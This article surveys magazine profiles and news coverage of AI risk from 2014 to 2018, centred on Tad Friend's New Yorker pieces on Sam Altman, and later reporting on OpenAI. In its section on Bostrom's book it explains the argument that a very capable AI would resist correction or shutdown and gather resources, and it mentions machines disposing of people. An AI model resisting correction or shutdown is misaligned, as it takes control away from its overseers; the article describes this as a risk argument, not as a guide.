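# Tad Friend's New Yorker articles and mainstream press coverage of AI risk, 2015–2018

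## How warnings about AI became news, 2014–2015

Tad Friend, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, wrote two long articles that discussed the possible dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. One was a 2016 profile of Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator and co-chaired the research group OpenAI. The other was a 2018 essay on fear of AI. Two other magazine articles from those years also covered the subject: Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also in *The New Yorker*, and Maureen Dowd's 2017 article in *Vanity Fair* on Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. News outlets had carried warnings about AI since the summer of 2014, before any of the four appeared, mostly in short items. By the time Khatchadourian's profile came out, the outlets' usual choices of sources and headlines had already drawn angry criticism.

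### The terms of the debate

The AI programs of 2014 each did one kind of thing, such as recognizing speech or playing chess. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) called the systems of the day "impressive but narrow" and imagined an extreme case in which they would match people on "virtually every intellectual task." Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," including scientific creativity and social skills.

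An existential risk is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A technology that put half the workforce out of a job would be a disaster but not an existential risk. Job losses, bias, surveillance and misuse are near-term harms, meaning damage from AI already in use or close to it. Much of the dispute over press coverage was about how much space each kind of danger got.

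Communication researchers call such choices framing. In his 1993 article *Framing*, which a Danish journal republished in translation in 2015, Robert Entman set out to replace the loose uses of the term with one definition. He defined framing as picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them prominent in a text to promote a certain view of the matter. Willamette University's page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes the English wording. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists using it identified civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression and proposed American support for the other side.

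Omitting information matters as much as including it. To show how strong the effect can be, Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 on average, and 72 percent chose the certain program. When the same programs were described by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none), only 22 percent chose the certain one. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text doesn't guarantee that it changed what readers thought.

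### From a philosophy book to the headlines

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain in July 2014. The book argues that once engineers build a machine with roughly human abilities, machines far beyond human abilities will probably follow soon after. Almost any final goal would give such a machine reason to keep running, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, so it would resist people who tried to correct it or switch it off. This resistance would matter less if the machine's goal were a good one, but a goal that sounds harmless to a person may lose its intended meaning when a programmer turns it into code. The Fiscal Times (2015) repeated Bostrom's example of a machine told to make people smile, which might paralyze their facial muscles into a fixed grin because jokes would be less efficient.

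The danger comes from a very capable machine with a badly specified goal, even if the machine hates no one. That idea is hard to put in a headline, and The Fiscal Times ran its careful summary under one about the "rise of the machines."

Some reviewers found the book hard to read, but it reached number 17 on *The New York Times*'s list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Musk brought it to a far larger audience on August 3, when he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes."

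In October, Musk went further at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He guessed that AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, and said he was inclined to favor some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. His best-known line was that with AI "we're summoning the demon," which he compared to stories in which a man trusts a pentagram and holy water to control one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier, printed his remarks at length.

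Press coverage left out Musk's hedges. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, Kedmey (2014) wrote in *Time* that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms" that AI could pose the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Kedmey took the remarks from *The Washington Post*, and *Fortune* republished Kedmey's item, so one university talk produced at least three pieces of news. A good deal of early AI coverage consisted of follow-up reports, which are items whose main source is another outlet's article.

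Stephen Hawking gave his best-known warning about AI in an interview published on December 2, 2014, after a BBC reporter asked about his new speech software, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. Hawking replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race," because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chat program Cleverbot and was less alarmed. He expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time," though he allowed that a machine cleverer than its makers might conceivably destroy them. The article also restated Musk's earlier guess as a flat claim that AI "is" our biggest existential threat.

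Bill Gates joined in on January 28, 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He said he agreed with Musk and was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines to do many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become a concern a few decades later. He also told a questioner that programming was still a safe career. The Week's *Bill Gates* turned his concern into the headline claim that AI "is a threat to humans." To its credit, the magazine also included the view of Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Gates's own company, Microsoft, who had said days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risk.

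These warnings were connected, though readers who met them one at a time could easily have taken them for separate discoveries. Gates cited Musk, and Musk cited Bostrom. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom all sat on the advisory board of one small organization, the Future of Life Institute (University of Georgia newsletter, 2015). The number of famous names was therefore a poor measure of how many people had reached the conclusion on their own, although that does not make the worry mistaken.

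### One letter and two headlines

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with dangers to humanity as a whole, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on January 2–4, 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. About 70 researchers came. The organizers invited no reporters so that people could speak freely. On January 11 the institute released an open letter.

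In the Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories note steady progress in speech recognition, driverless vehicles and translation. They expect enormous benefits from AI and do not think the end of disease and poverty "unfathomable." They say AI research has so far dealt largely with techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose," and recommend more work on making AI robust and beneficial, because the systems people build "must do what we want them to do." Their strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls." They do not use the words risk, danger or superintelligence, or ask anyone to slow down or stop. An attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), lists examples of useful projects in computer science, law, ethics and economics,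 and includes a section on superintelligence.

The next day the technology site CNET published *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). The BBC's story was titled *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. The letter and the two headlines have little in common when compared on the four functions that Entman assigned to frames.

| Job of the frame | Letter from the Future of Life Institute | Statt's CNET headline | BBC News headline |
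|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Research has favored capability over benefit to society | Machines endanger mankind | AI research needs restraint |
| Cause | Techniques developed without regard to purpose | The machines | The researchers |
| Moral judgment | The possible good is great enough to deserve care | Mankind needs protectors | Experts accept a duty to hold back |
| Remedy | More research, in more disciplines | Experts standing guard | Less research, or slower |

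The BBC headline came close to reversing the letter's recommendation, since the signatories wanted more research and "rein in" suggests curbing it. The story itself was milder. Its writer mentioned the hope of ending disease and poverty, then short-term research on job losses and long-term research on limiting the damage if an AI system running infrastructure broke down. But the writer opened with Hawking and Musk as the named signers and closed with Hawking's December interview, which was not part of the letter. Statt began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind," decades away, and described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond human control, then quoted its actual recommendation.

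The news agency AFP also covered the letter on January 12, under the headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Its reporter wrote that the signers wanted more study of indiscriminate automatic weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control over AI systems. The article listed loss of control third, giving it about as much weight as the signers had.

Erik Sofge, a technology writer, attacked the CNET and BBC stories that same week in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called the BBC headline a "falsehood" and described how reporters produce such stories. In his account, the reporter reads a document online, interviews none of the people who wrote it, and adds old remarks by Musk and Hawking as context. These are always "the same non-AI researchers," who sound authoritative because they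 are brilliant at something else. An editor then supplies a frightening headline. Sofge thought reporters kept working this way partly because it was fast, and partly because experts tend to say that "the theater isn't on fire," which would have spoiled the story.

Sofge called people involved with the letter himself. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to it, told him that one purpose had been to calm the public and direct attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software unintentionally breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Selman described an AI takeover as "one angle that you could worry about," but not a big worry for him and his colleagues. He doubted that more computing power would cause a sudden leap in ability, because the difficulty of many problems grows faster than the resources available to solve them. Viktoriya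 Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had hoped to present AI researchers as responsible people.

Many AI researchers had also signed the letter, which is an obvious reply to the complaint about non-researchers. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated the day of release, counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Tom Dietterich, president of its main scientific association; Horvitz of Microsoft; and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. *AI Magazine* printed the letter that December in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), under ten names that did not include Musk or Hawking. Statt's opening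 paragraphs also name DeepMind's founders and researchers at IBM and Microsoft, but not Musk or Hawking.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only outsiders cared about AI safety. It is a weaker answer to Sofge, who was complaining about the people reporters quoted. Signing the letter also didn't commit anyone to Hawking's view. Horvitz signed and saw no great risk. Selman, who helped with the text, thought superintelligence was a job for "a few people." Bostrom, who was very worried, also signed. The text was broad enough to leave the question of extinction open, so reporters who used the signatures as evidence that experts feared it were reading that into the letter.

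Sofge also overreached. He wrote that researchers extremely concerned about superintelligence were in the "extreme minority" but gave no count, and he accused journalists in general of lying on the basis of two stories. The institute was also more concerned than he had made it sound. On January 15 Musk announced $10 million for research grants that it would administer, and spoke of scenarios in which civilization does not recover. Sofge added a note to the Popular Science article saying he might have underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. He predicted, correctly, that journalists would now have another quotation from Musk, who was not an AI researcher.

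### The founding of OpenAI

By the end of 2015, people worried about AI had a well-funded organization. Altman had written that year that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. On December 11, he and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. They and other backers, including the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing arm, committed $1 billion to it, most of it for later years. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much it could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. They meant to publish their research and share any patents, and they hoped AI would be spread as widely "as is possible safely." *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release with that wording the same day, but the copy now on OpenAI's website omits the word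 "safely."

Reporters covered OpenAI's founding in two quite different ways. A Quartz item, which appears as World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), opened with "The robots are coming" and Silicon Valley's wish to have them on our side, though the founding statement doesn't mention robots. In *Fortune*, Higginbotham's *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2015) welcomed the laboratory but asked why everyone involved came from the technology business. She wanted to include people from Washington and activists who believed that biased software had already harmed their communities. She described a present problem, caused by programmers who build their own assumptions into software. A national business magazine therefore published the case for near-term concerns over existential ones on the day OpenAI began.

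Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom had appeared a few weeks earlier. The four magazine articles, in order:

- **November 2015:** Raffi Khatchadourian, "The Doomsday Invention," *The New Yorker*, on Nick Bostrom
- **October 2016:** Tad Friend, "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny," *The New Yorker*
- **March 2017 (online):** Maureen Dowd, "Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse," *Vanity Fair*
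- **May 2018:** Tad Friend, "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?," *The New Yorker*

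## Tad Friend's two articles and what other outlets took from them

Friend's 13-page profile of Altman appeared in *The New Yorker*'s October 10, 2016, issue, ten months after OpenAI was founded. The magazine titled it "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online. Lashinsky (2016) wrote in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle* that he needed about two weeks to finish it. He recommended it to readers of *Fortune*'s technology newsletter as dense, ambitious and "a delightful read," but found it "maddening" that so many words went to a socially awkward 31-year-old futurist.

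The main subject was Y Combinator, which puts groups of startups, called batches, through a program in which they compete for money from venture capitalists. Lashinsky described Altman as a master networker, an empire builder and "a warrior for the battle for the human race" against the destructive potential of AI. Danger from AI was one topic in a long story about startups and ambition. The story also covered job losses, but optimistically. Altman wanted to pay everyone a stipend once robots did all the work, because the money would free "that one person in a million who can create the next Apple."

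The profile described OpenAI as a non-profit that Altman ran with Musk alongside his main job. The San Francisco news site SFist called OpenAI's mission vague, and its writer thought the two men were giving themselves "a very nice backhanded compliment" by imagining that they had so much power and responsibility. Talk of danger may well flatter the people who build a technology, but that doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

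Of Altman's remarks on AI that other outlets reprinted, the most substantial were about a "merge" of people and machines. He told Friend that phones already control us and that any future without a merge would bring conflict: "we enslave the A.I. or it enslaves us." In the extreme version, people would upload their brains to the cloud, which he said he'd love. Griffin (2016) printed these lines in *The Independent* at the very end of *Tech billionaires convinced we live in the Matrix are secretly funding scientists*, a story about something else. Griffin introduced them by writing that Altman worried about the devices around us extinguishing all consciousness in the universe, but in the quotation that follows, Altman says it is our descendants who will either do that or conquer the galaxy.

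### The survival supplies

In one scene of the profile, Altman told some puzzled listeners that his hobbies were racing cars, flying rented planes and, as an "odd one," preparing for survival. He explained that when his friends got drunk, they talked about how the world would end. He said that a Dutch laboratory had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus far more contagious five years earlier, and that the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years had since become "nonzero." The other popular scenarios were "A.I. that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli army and land in Big Sur, on the California coast. If a pandemic came, his backup plan was to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

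The passage gives a history and a rough probability to the virus, and only four words to AI. SFist reprinted nearly all of the passage, but opened its item by saying that Altman could see the future and that he saw "an apocalypse caused by artificial intelligence."

Business Insider gave the three scenarios equal space in a list, but its reporter wrote that AI would "become sentient" before attacking. Altman hadn't mentioned sentience in the passage, and Bostrom's argument about badly specified goals doesn't depend on it. But the reporter also emailed Altman, which most writers of follow-up reports don't do. He replied that most of his friends didn't expect the world to end, but thought technology made it more volatile and left "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for," meaning a small chance of an extreme outcome. He added that Big Sur was his favorite place anyway and that the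 supplies appealed to "little boy survival fantasies." He said he collected them for fun and never expected to use them.

Those qualifications had disappeared from the coverage by November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Reporters looking for background returned to the profile. The full headline of The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* adds "In Case AI Takes Over," although the article quotes all three scenarios. In Fortune (2023), Paige Hagy combined two of them, writing that Altman's friends feared "AI uprisings that throw nations into fights over scarce resources." The headline of Business Insider's *Meet OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, who learned to code at 8* also called him "a doomsday prepper." Because Altman now ran the best-known AI company in the world, readers could easily assume that he had been stockpiling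 supplies to protect himself from his own company's product.

The New Zealand plan changed even more. Friend had tied it only to a pandemic. Mark O'Connell's 2018 *Guardian* article, which the Pulitzer Center also carries, extended it to "rampaging AI" and war between nuclear powers. According to a later item from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Thiel told Altman about his own plan to escape a natural disaster or political breakdown. That item doesn't mention a pandemic. *Peter Thiel Flees to Argentina*, a 2026 item in the newsletter The Nerd Reich, mentions the supplies and the flight but gives no cause.

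This minor detail may have had the largest practical effect of anything in the profile. O'Connell wrote that immediately after the profile appeared, Matt Nippert, a reporter at the *New Zealand Herald*, began to investigate how Thiel had acquired his retreat, a former sheep station of 477 acres. Foreigners who want that much land usually go through strict government vetting. Nippert found that Thiel had avoided it because he had become a citizen in 2011, after spending no more than 12 days in the country. *Here's Why Peter Thiel Was So Excited to Become a Citizen* (Chan, 2017) reported that lawmakers demanded an explanation and the government released papers from his application. O'Connell's account is better evidence for the order of events than for the cause. If he is right about both, a remark about surviving a pandemic led to a political scandal unrelated to AI.

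### Two billionaires and the simulation

Near the end of the profile, Friend wrote that many people in Silicon Valley had become obsessed with the simulation hypothesis, the idea that a computer fabricates what we experience as reality. He added that two tech billionaires were interested enough to "secretly engage scientists to work on breaking us out of the simulation." He didn't name the billionaires or say what the scientists were doing.

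Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help breaking humans out* (2016) appeared on October 3. Griffin's story followed on October 6, and Cafolla's *Tech billionaires funding ways to break us out of the Matrix* (2016) appeared in the magazine *Dazed* on October 7. *The Guardian* also covered the claim, in a report that the Oxford Martin School reposted. Other versions include Mic's *Tech billionaires are trying to develop a way to break us out*, IBTimes UK's *Take the red pill*, Big Think's *Two billionaires are financing an escape from the real matrix*, McGrath's *These Tech Billionaires Believe We're Living In The Matrix* for the women's site The Debrief, and an article in Digital Trends. All of them are based on one sentence of Friend's, but their wording varies a good deal.

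| Writer or outlet | Who is acting | What they are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | "two tech billionaires" | "secretly engage scientists" |
| *The Guardian*, via the Oxford Martin School | "two tech billionaires" | "secretly engaging scientists" |
| Business Insider | "two billionaires" | "apparently pouring money into breaking us out" |
| Griffin | "at least two" billionaires | "pouring money into efforts to break humans out" |
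| Cafolla | "two billionaires" | "funding scientists to break us out" |
| Mic | "at least two tech billionaires" | "recruiting scientists and funding research" |
| IBTimes UK | "some of tech's top minds" | "funding a solution" |
| Big Think | "two billionaires" | "financing an escape" |
| Digital Trends | "some of" the "powerful tech leaders" | "investing in ways to help us break out" |
| McGrath | "these tech billionaires" | "spending all their money on getting us out" |

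People who engage scientists usually pay them, so "funding" is a fair guess. "Pouring money" implies a large amount, which Friend's sentence doesn't support, and "all their money" is a joke or an invention. Business Insider's reporter qualified the claim with "apparently." Three days later, Griffin dropped that qualifier and changed two billionaires to "at least two," though he admitted that the form of the work wasn't clear.

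Several writers also reported interest in an idea as belief in it. A rich person might pay for research into a strange idea that he thinks has a one percent chance of being true. But Griffin wrote that some of the world's richest people "are convinced" of it, and the line under his headline listed Bank of America among the believers. According to Mic, the bank's analysts had put the chance at 20 to 50 percent.

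Digital Trends made a different kind of error. Bruce Brown cited *Vanity Fair* for the story but attributed Friend's own sentence to Altman, as something he "told The New Yorker." This turned a reporter's unsourced aside into testimony from an insider who might know the two men. The reports in Business Insider, Mic and *The Independent* quote Friend's sentence correctly, so their readers could at least check the summary against the original. McGrath didn't mention *The New Yorker*.

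None of this reporting identified the billionaires. Business Insider's writer suggested Musk or Thiel. Big Think's writer suspected Altman, partly because of a joke in the profile. When Friend remarked that he had never seen Altman go to the bathroom in several days of interviews, Altman promised to go more often "so you humans don't realize that I'm the A.I." In April 2017, the fact-checking site Snopes (2017) quoted Friend's sentence accurately and noted that the two men had still not been identified.

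The simulation hypothesis is connected to the AI debate because Bostrom wrote the best-known paper on it. In Mic's summary, he argued that one of three things must be true: no species gets advanced enough to build such simulations, those that do have no interest in running them, or we are almost certainly living in one. But the argument isn't a warning about AI, and readers who knew the profile only from these stories would have learned almost nothing about why Altman thought AI might be dangerous. Business Insider's reporter reduced the whole passage on the merge to "theories about being controlled by technology."

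Both details were easy to lift out of a long article because each takes only a sentence or two, makes sense to someone who has never heard of Y Combinator, and has rich men doing something odd. Altman's reasons for co-founding OpenAI were harder to lift out, since they depend on an argument about what machines might do. It probably also helped that anyone could write the simulation story in an hour, by the method Sofge had complained of, without interviewing anybody. The two exceptions, the email to Altman and Nippert's inquiry in New Zealand, added facts that Friend's readers didn't have. Still, nobody seems to have counted how many people knew the profile only at second hand, and some writers, including Lashinsky, did pass on its main subject.

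### The 2018 essay

Friend returned to AI in May 2018 with "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?", this time making the technology the subject of the whole piece. He discussed several recent books whose authors, according to Deric Bownds in MindBlog's *How much should A.I. frighten us?* (2018), consider it inevitable that people will develop an AGI far beyond human abilities. Bownds called the essay fascinating and took its main suggestion to be that thinking about AI can help clarify what makes us human, "for better and for worse." He shared its concluding paragraphs with his readers, whereas the follow-up reports on the profile had mostly repeated its odd details.

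Friend's article about AI drew less response in other publications than two asides in his article about a startup investor. Web searches turn up no reply, letter or scholarly paper about the AI essay, although they may miss citations in journals and law reviews. One possible reason is that the essay discusses books, so it offers other outlets few details to repeat, like the gas masks in the investor article, and reporters who wanted the arguments could go to the books. That is a guess, and the lack of published response doesn't show that few people read the essay or that it failed to persuade them.

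### Altman in 2023 and 2026

Altman left Y Combinator in 2019 to run OpenAI full-time, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made him famous. The following September, Elizabeth Weil quoted what he had told Friend in 2016 in New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). Its subheading reads, "OpenAI's CEO thinks he knows our future. What do we know about him?" Friend's profile was useful to her because it recorded how Altman had talked before he had much power. Altman also told Weil that he sympathized with the view that "something like OpenAI is supposed to be a government project," a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated in a story about her article.

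*The New Yorker* returned to Altman in April 2026 with an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) puts it at more than 16,000 words. According to Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026), they spent 18 months on it, interviewed more than a hundred people and read private messages and documents. The Italian newspaper said the article portrayed Altman as a chronic liar. Like Weil, Farrow and Marantz compared Altman to Robert Oppenheimer, as the host noted in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

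Altman cooperated with both *New Yorker* articles. For the 2016 profile, Friend spent days with him and spoke to his mother, and SFist's writer came away from the piece seeing Altman as a "slightly stilted savant." For the 2026 article, Farrow and Marantz interviewed him many times and gave him room to answer, but they compared what he said with memos, contracts and colleagues' memories. As a result, their article treated his statements about AI danger as commitments he might have broken, whereas in 2016 they had been among the ideas that, as Lashinsky put it, came out of Altman's mouth "without a trace of irony."

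*OpenAI #16*, a detailed account by the AI blogger Zvi, gives several examples. Farrow and Marantz quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine need not be evil to kill everyone, and would more likely wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. This is close to Bostrom's argument and much more careful than "A.I. that attacks us." They reported that fear of AI, and the promise to handle it responsibly, helped OpenAI recruit people who took large pay cuts. In the summer of 2017, less than a year after Friend's profile, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. He promised one official evidence but never sent it. Altman told the reporters he didn't recall making the claim in exactly those terms.

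In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between one and two percent. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it kept the better chips for work that made money. By June 2025, Altman was writing much more optimistically about superintelligence, promising that "we'll all get better stuff." Zvi, a persistent critic of the company, concluded that Altman had played the risks up or down depending on what was useful to him.

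Zvi thought the investigation was mostly fair, but he placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and would have cut some of the material. Farrow and Marantz conceded that the two main sets of internal documents contained no "smoking gun," only many smaller alleged deceptions. The contrast with Friend's 2016 profile does not prove that he was credulous. A profile and an investigation are different kinds of article, and OpenAI was only ten months old when he wrote, so there was little conduct to compare with its promises.

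## How the profiles of Bostrom and Musk presented the danger

Friend's profile of Altman covered the danger from AI alongside startups, stipends and gas masks. Khatchadourian and Dowd each profiled a man already known for warning about AI. Khatchadourian wrote about Bostrom, a philosopher with an argument about the danger. Dowd wrote about Musk, an industrialist, and much of what other writers took from her article concerned what he and his rivals thought of each other.

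### Khatchadourian on Bostrom

On November 17, 2015, the Future of Life Institute recommended "The Doomsday Invention" on its website. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, promised readers extensive background on Bostrom and on what AI might bring, good or bad. She repeated the history of his book, which he had planned as a survey of every existential risk until the chapter on AI began to dominate.

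She also quoted a passage on how Bostrom came to study extinction in the 1990s. He didn't think doomsday was imminent, and Khatchadourian compared his interest in risk to an insurance agent's. Bostrom reasoned that however improbable extinction may be, its consequences are "near-infinitely bad," so even a tiny reduction in the chance of it is worth a nearly infinite amount. For example, if the future could hold a million billion lives, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save a million lives on average.

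Bostrom's reasoning explains how a calm person can spend a career on an event he considers unlikely. Headlines about Hawking and Musk had made it sound as if disaster was being forecast, but his reasoning doesn't depend on a forecast. Its weakness is that it applies to any imaginable catastrophe, and nobody can measure a chance of one in a billion. Even *Nick Bostrom an introduction*, a friendly Effective Altruism Forum guide to his work, warns that some of his rough calculations "might seem dubious."

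The institute had a stake in the article it recommended. Bostrom sat on its science advisory board, as Conn disclosed, and Khatchadourian had mentioned its Puerto Rico conference and quoted Max Tegmark, one of its founders. Conn's item named no skeptical researcher, and the only doubt she passed on was that superintelligence was probably decades away, "if it happens at all." Readers who knew the profile only through her item could not tell how much space Khatchadourian gave critics.

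The email newsletter NextDraft picked out a different sentence that month. Its *Barbied Wire* reported that true AI might pose a danger exceeding "every previous threat from technology," including nuclear weapons, a comparison Musk had also made on Twitter. The newsletter kept both conditions in Khatchadourian's sentence, that someone actually achieves true AI and that people fail to manage its development carefully. The next item covered a near-term harm, a Barbie doll that recorded children's conversations.

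Later writers have used the profile mainly as a source on Bostrom's life. The journalist Tom Ough borrowed *The New Yorker*'s description of Bostrom's teenage awakening in 1989, when Bostrom took a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing. Ough used it in *The misfit prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom and the institute, which Oxford had by then closed. The guide on the Effective Altruism Forum also refers readers to the profile for biography. Bostrom still links to it from his website, where he labels it "old."

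### Dowd on Musk

According to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), Dowd portrayed Musk as terrified of AI and unhappy with Silicon Valley's eagerness to build it. He wanted people to settle other planets partly to have a "bolt-hole" if AI "goes rogue and turns on humanity." He had invested in DeepMind to keep a "wary eye" on the laboratory, not to make a fortune. He also thought Larry Page, who ran Google's parent company, Alphabet, might create "something evil by accident." That phrase is the closest Newser's summary comes to Bostrom's argument, since an accident requires no malice from the programmer or the machine.

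In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson (2023) wrote that Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, at a conference in 2012 and then showed him around his rocket factory. Musk told him that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told Musk to add AI to the list, because superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of people. Musk thought about this in silence for almost a minute. He promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

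If Isaacson is right, Musk wanted to go to Mars before he worried about AI, and a head of the laboratory he came to fear added AI to his list of dangers. A Mars colony would also protect people better from an asteroid than from a superintelligence, which could presumably build rockets to reach it.

Page and Musk disagreed about more than the chance of an accident. In Isaacson's account of a 2013 birthday party, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence, or even consciousness. He thought this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and he accused Musk of bias in favor of his own species. Musk agreed that he was "pro-human." They were arguing about what is worth preserving, which progress in computer science could not settle. However, Isaacson had long conversations with Musk and quotes Hassabis's recollections but none of Page's.

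Dowd also included other views. getAbstract's summary, *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, is subtitled "Not everyone agrees." Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, thought Dowd had done a "masterful job" of showing where well-known enthusiasts stood. One of them, Ray Kurzweil, who writes about a coming merger of people and machines, told Dowd that "both the promise and peril are deeply intertwined." Another, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had just left the Chinese company Baidu, found it fascinating that Musk had so quickly "inserted himself into the conversation on A.I.," and credited him with seeing that the technology would create enormous value.

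Kurzweil conceded the danger, and Ng's remark was about Musk. The critics in Newser's summary called Musk a "drama queen" who was building his brand. In the remarks that other writers reported, none of these people gave a reason to think very capable machines would be safe. Selman had at least given Popular Science a technical reason to doubt a sudden leap in ability.

Clancy also suspected Musk's motives. She wrote that he "doth protest too much," because Tesla's cars and SpaceX's rockets depended on machine learning. But a carmaker can use narrow AI and still fear superintelligence. Clancy wasn't sure his sincerity mattered, though, because either way he was "raising our collective consciousness."

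Another of Musk's biographers, Ashlee Vance, told Dowd that Musk was sincere and "brutally logical." Private evidence that came out years later mostly supports Vance. In February 2016, Musk wrote to a colleague at OpenAI that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress," and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." But he was discussing how much to pay recruits whom DeepMind also wanted, so his fear of the laboratory is hard to separate from his wish to beat it. Altman's opinion is also useful because he gave it after the two men had fallen out. Isaacson reported that Altman called Musk "a jerk" but thought that he did "really care."

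### How OpenAI's founders handled the press

The court case between Musk and Altman made that message and many others public. Several of them show that Musk was thinking about press coverage well before Dowd's article.

In November 2015, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's announcement. Brockman cared most about how it would sound to researchers they hoped to hire. Musk wanted to aim it more at the general public and link to a longer version for recruits, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed." He also thought that a budget of $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He therefore chose the figure partly for publicity, though he insisted it was real. In 2017, Newser was still calling OpenAI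 "a billion-dollar nonprofit," and "Billion-Dollar" is in the title of Dowd's article.

On December 8, three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the opening paragraphs were "what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes." He added that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. Each man drafted an opening in which the only danger was that too few people might control AI, and both wanted to spread the technology "as broadly as possible." Neither draft contains the word "safely," which is in the statement OpenAI published.

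The founders also discussed how open they would be. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied, "Yup." Two months later, a fact-checker at *Wired* asked Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was potentially dangerous. The draft didn't mention recruitment. He sent it to Musk to make sure that it matched what Musk would say, and Musk approved it.

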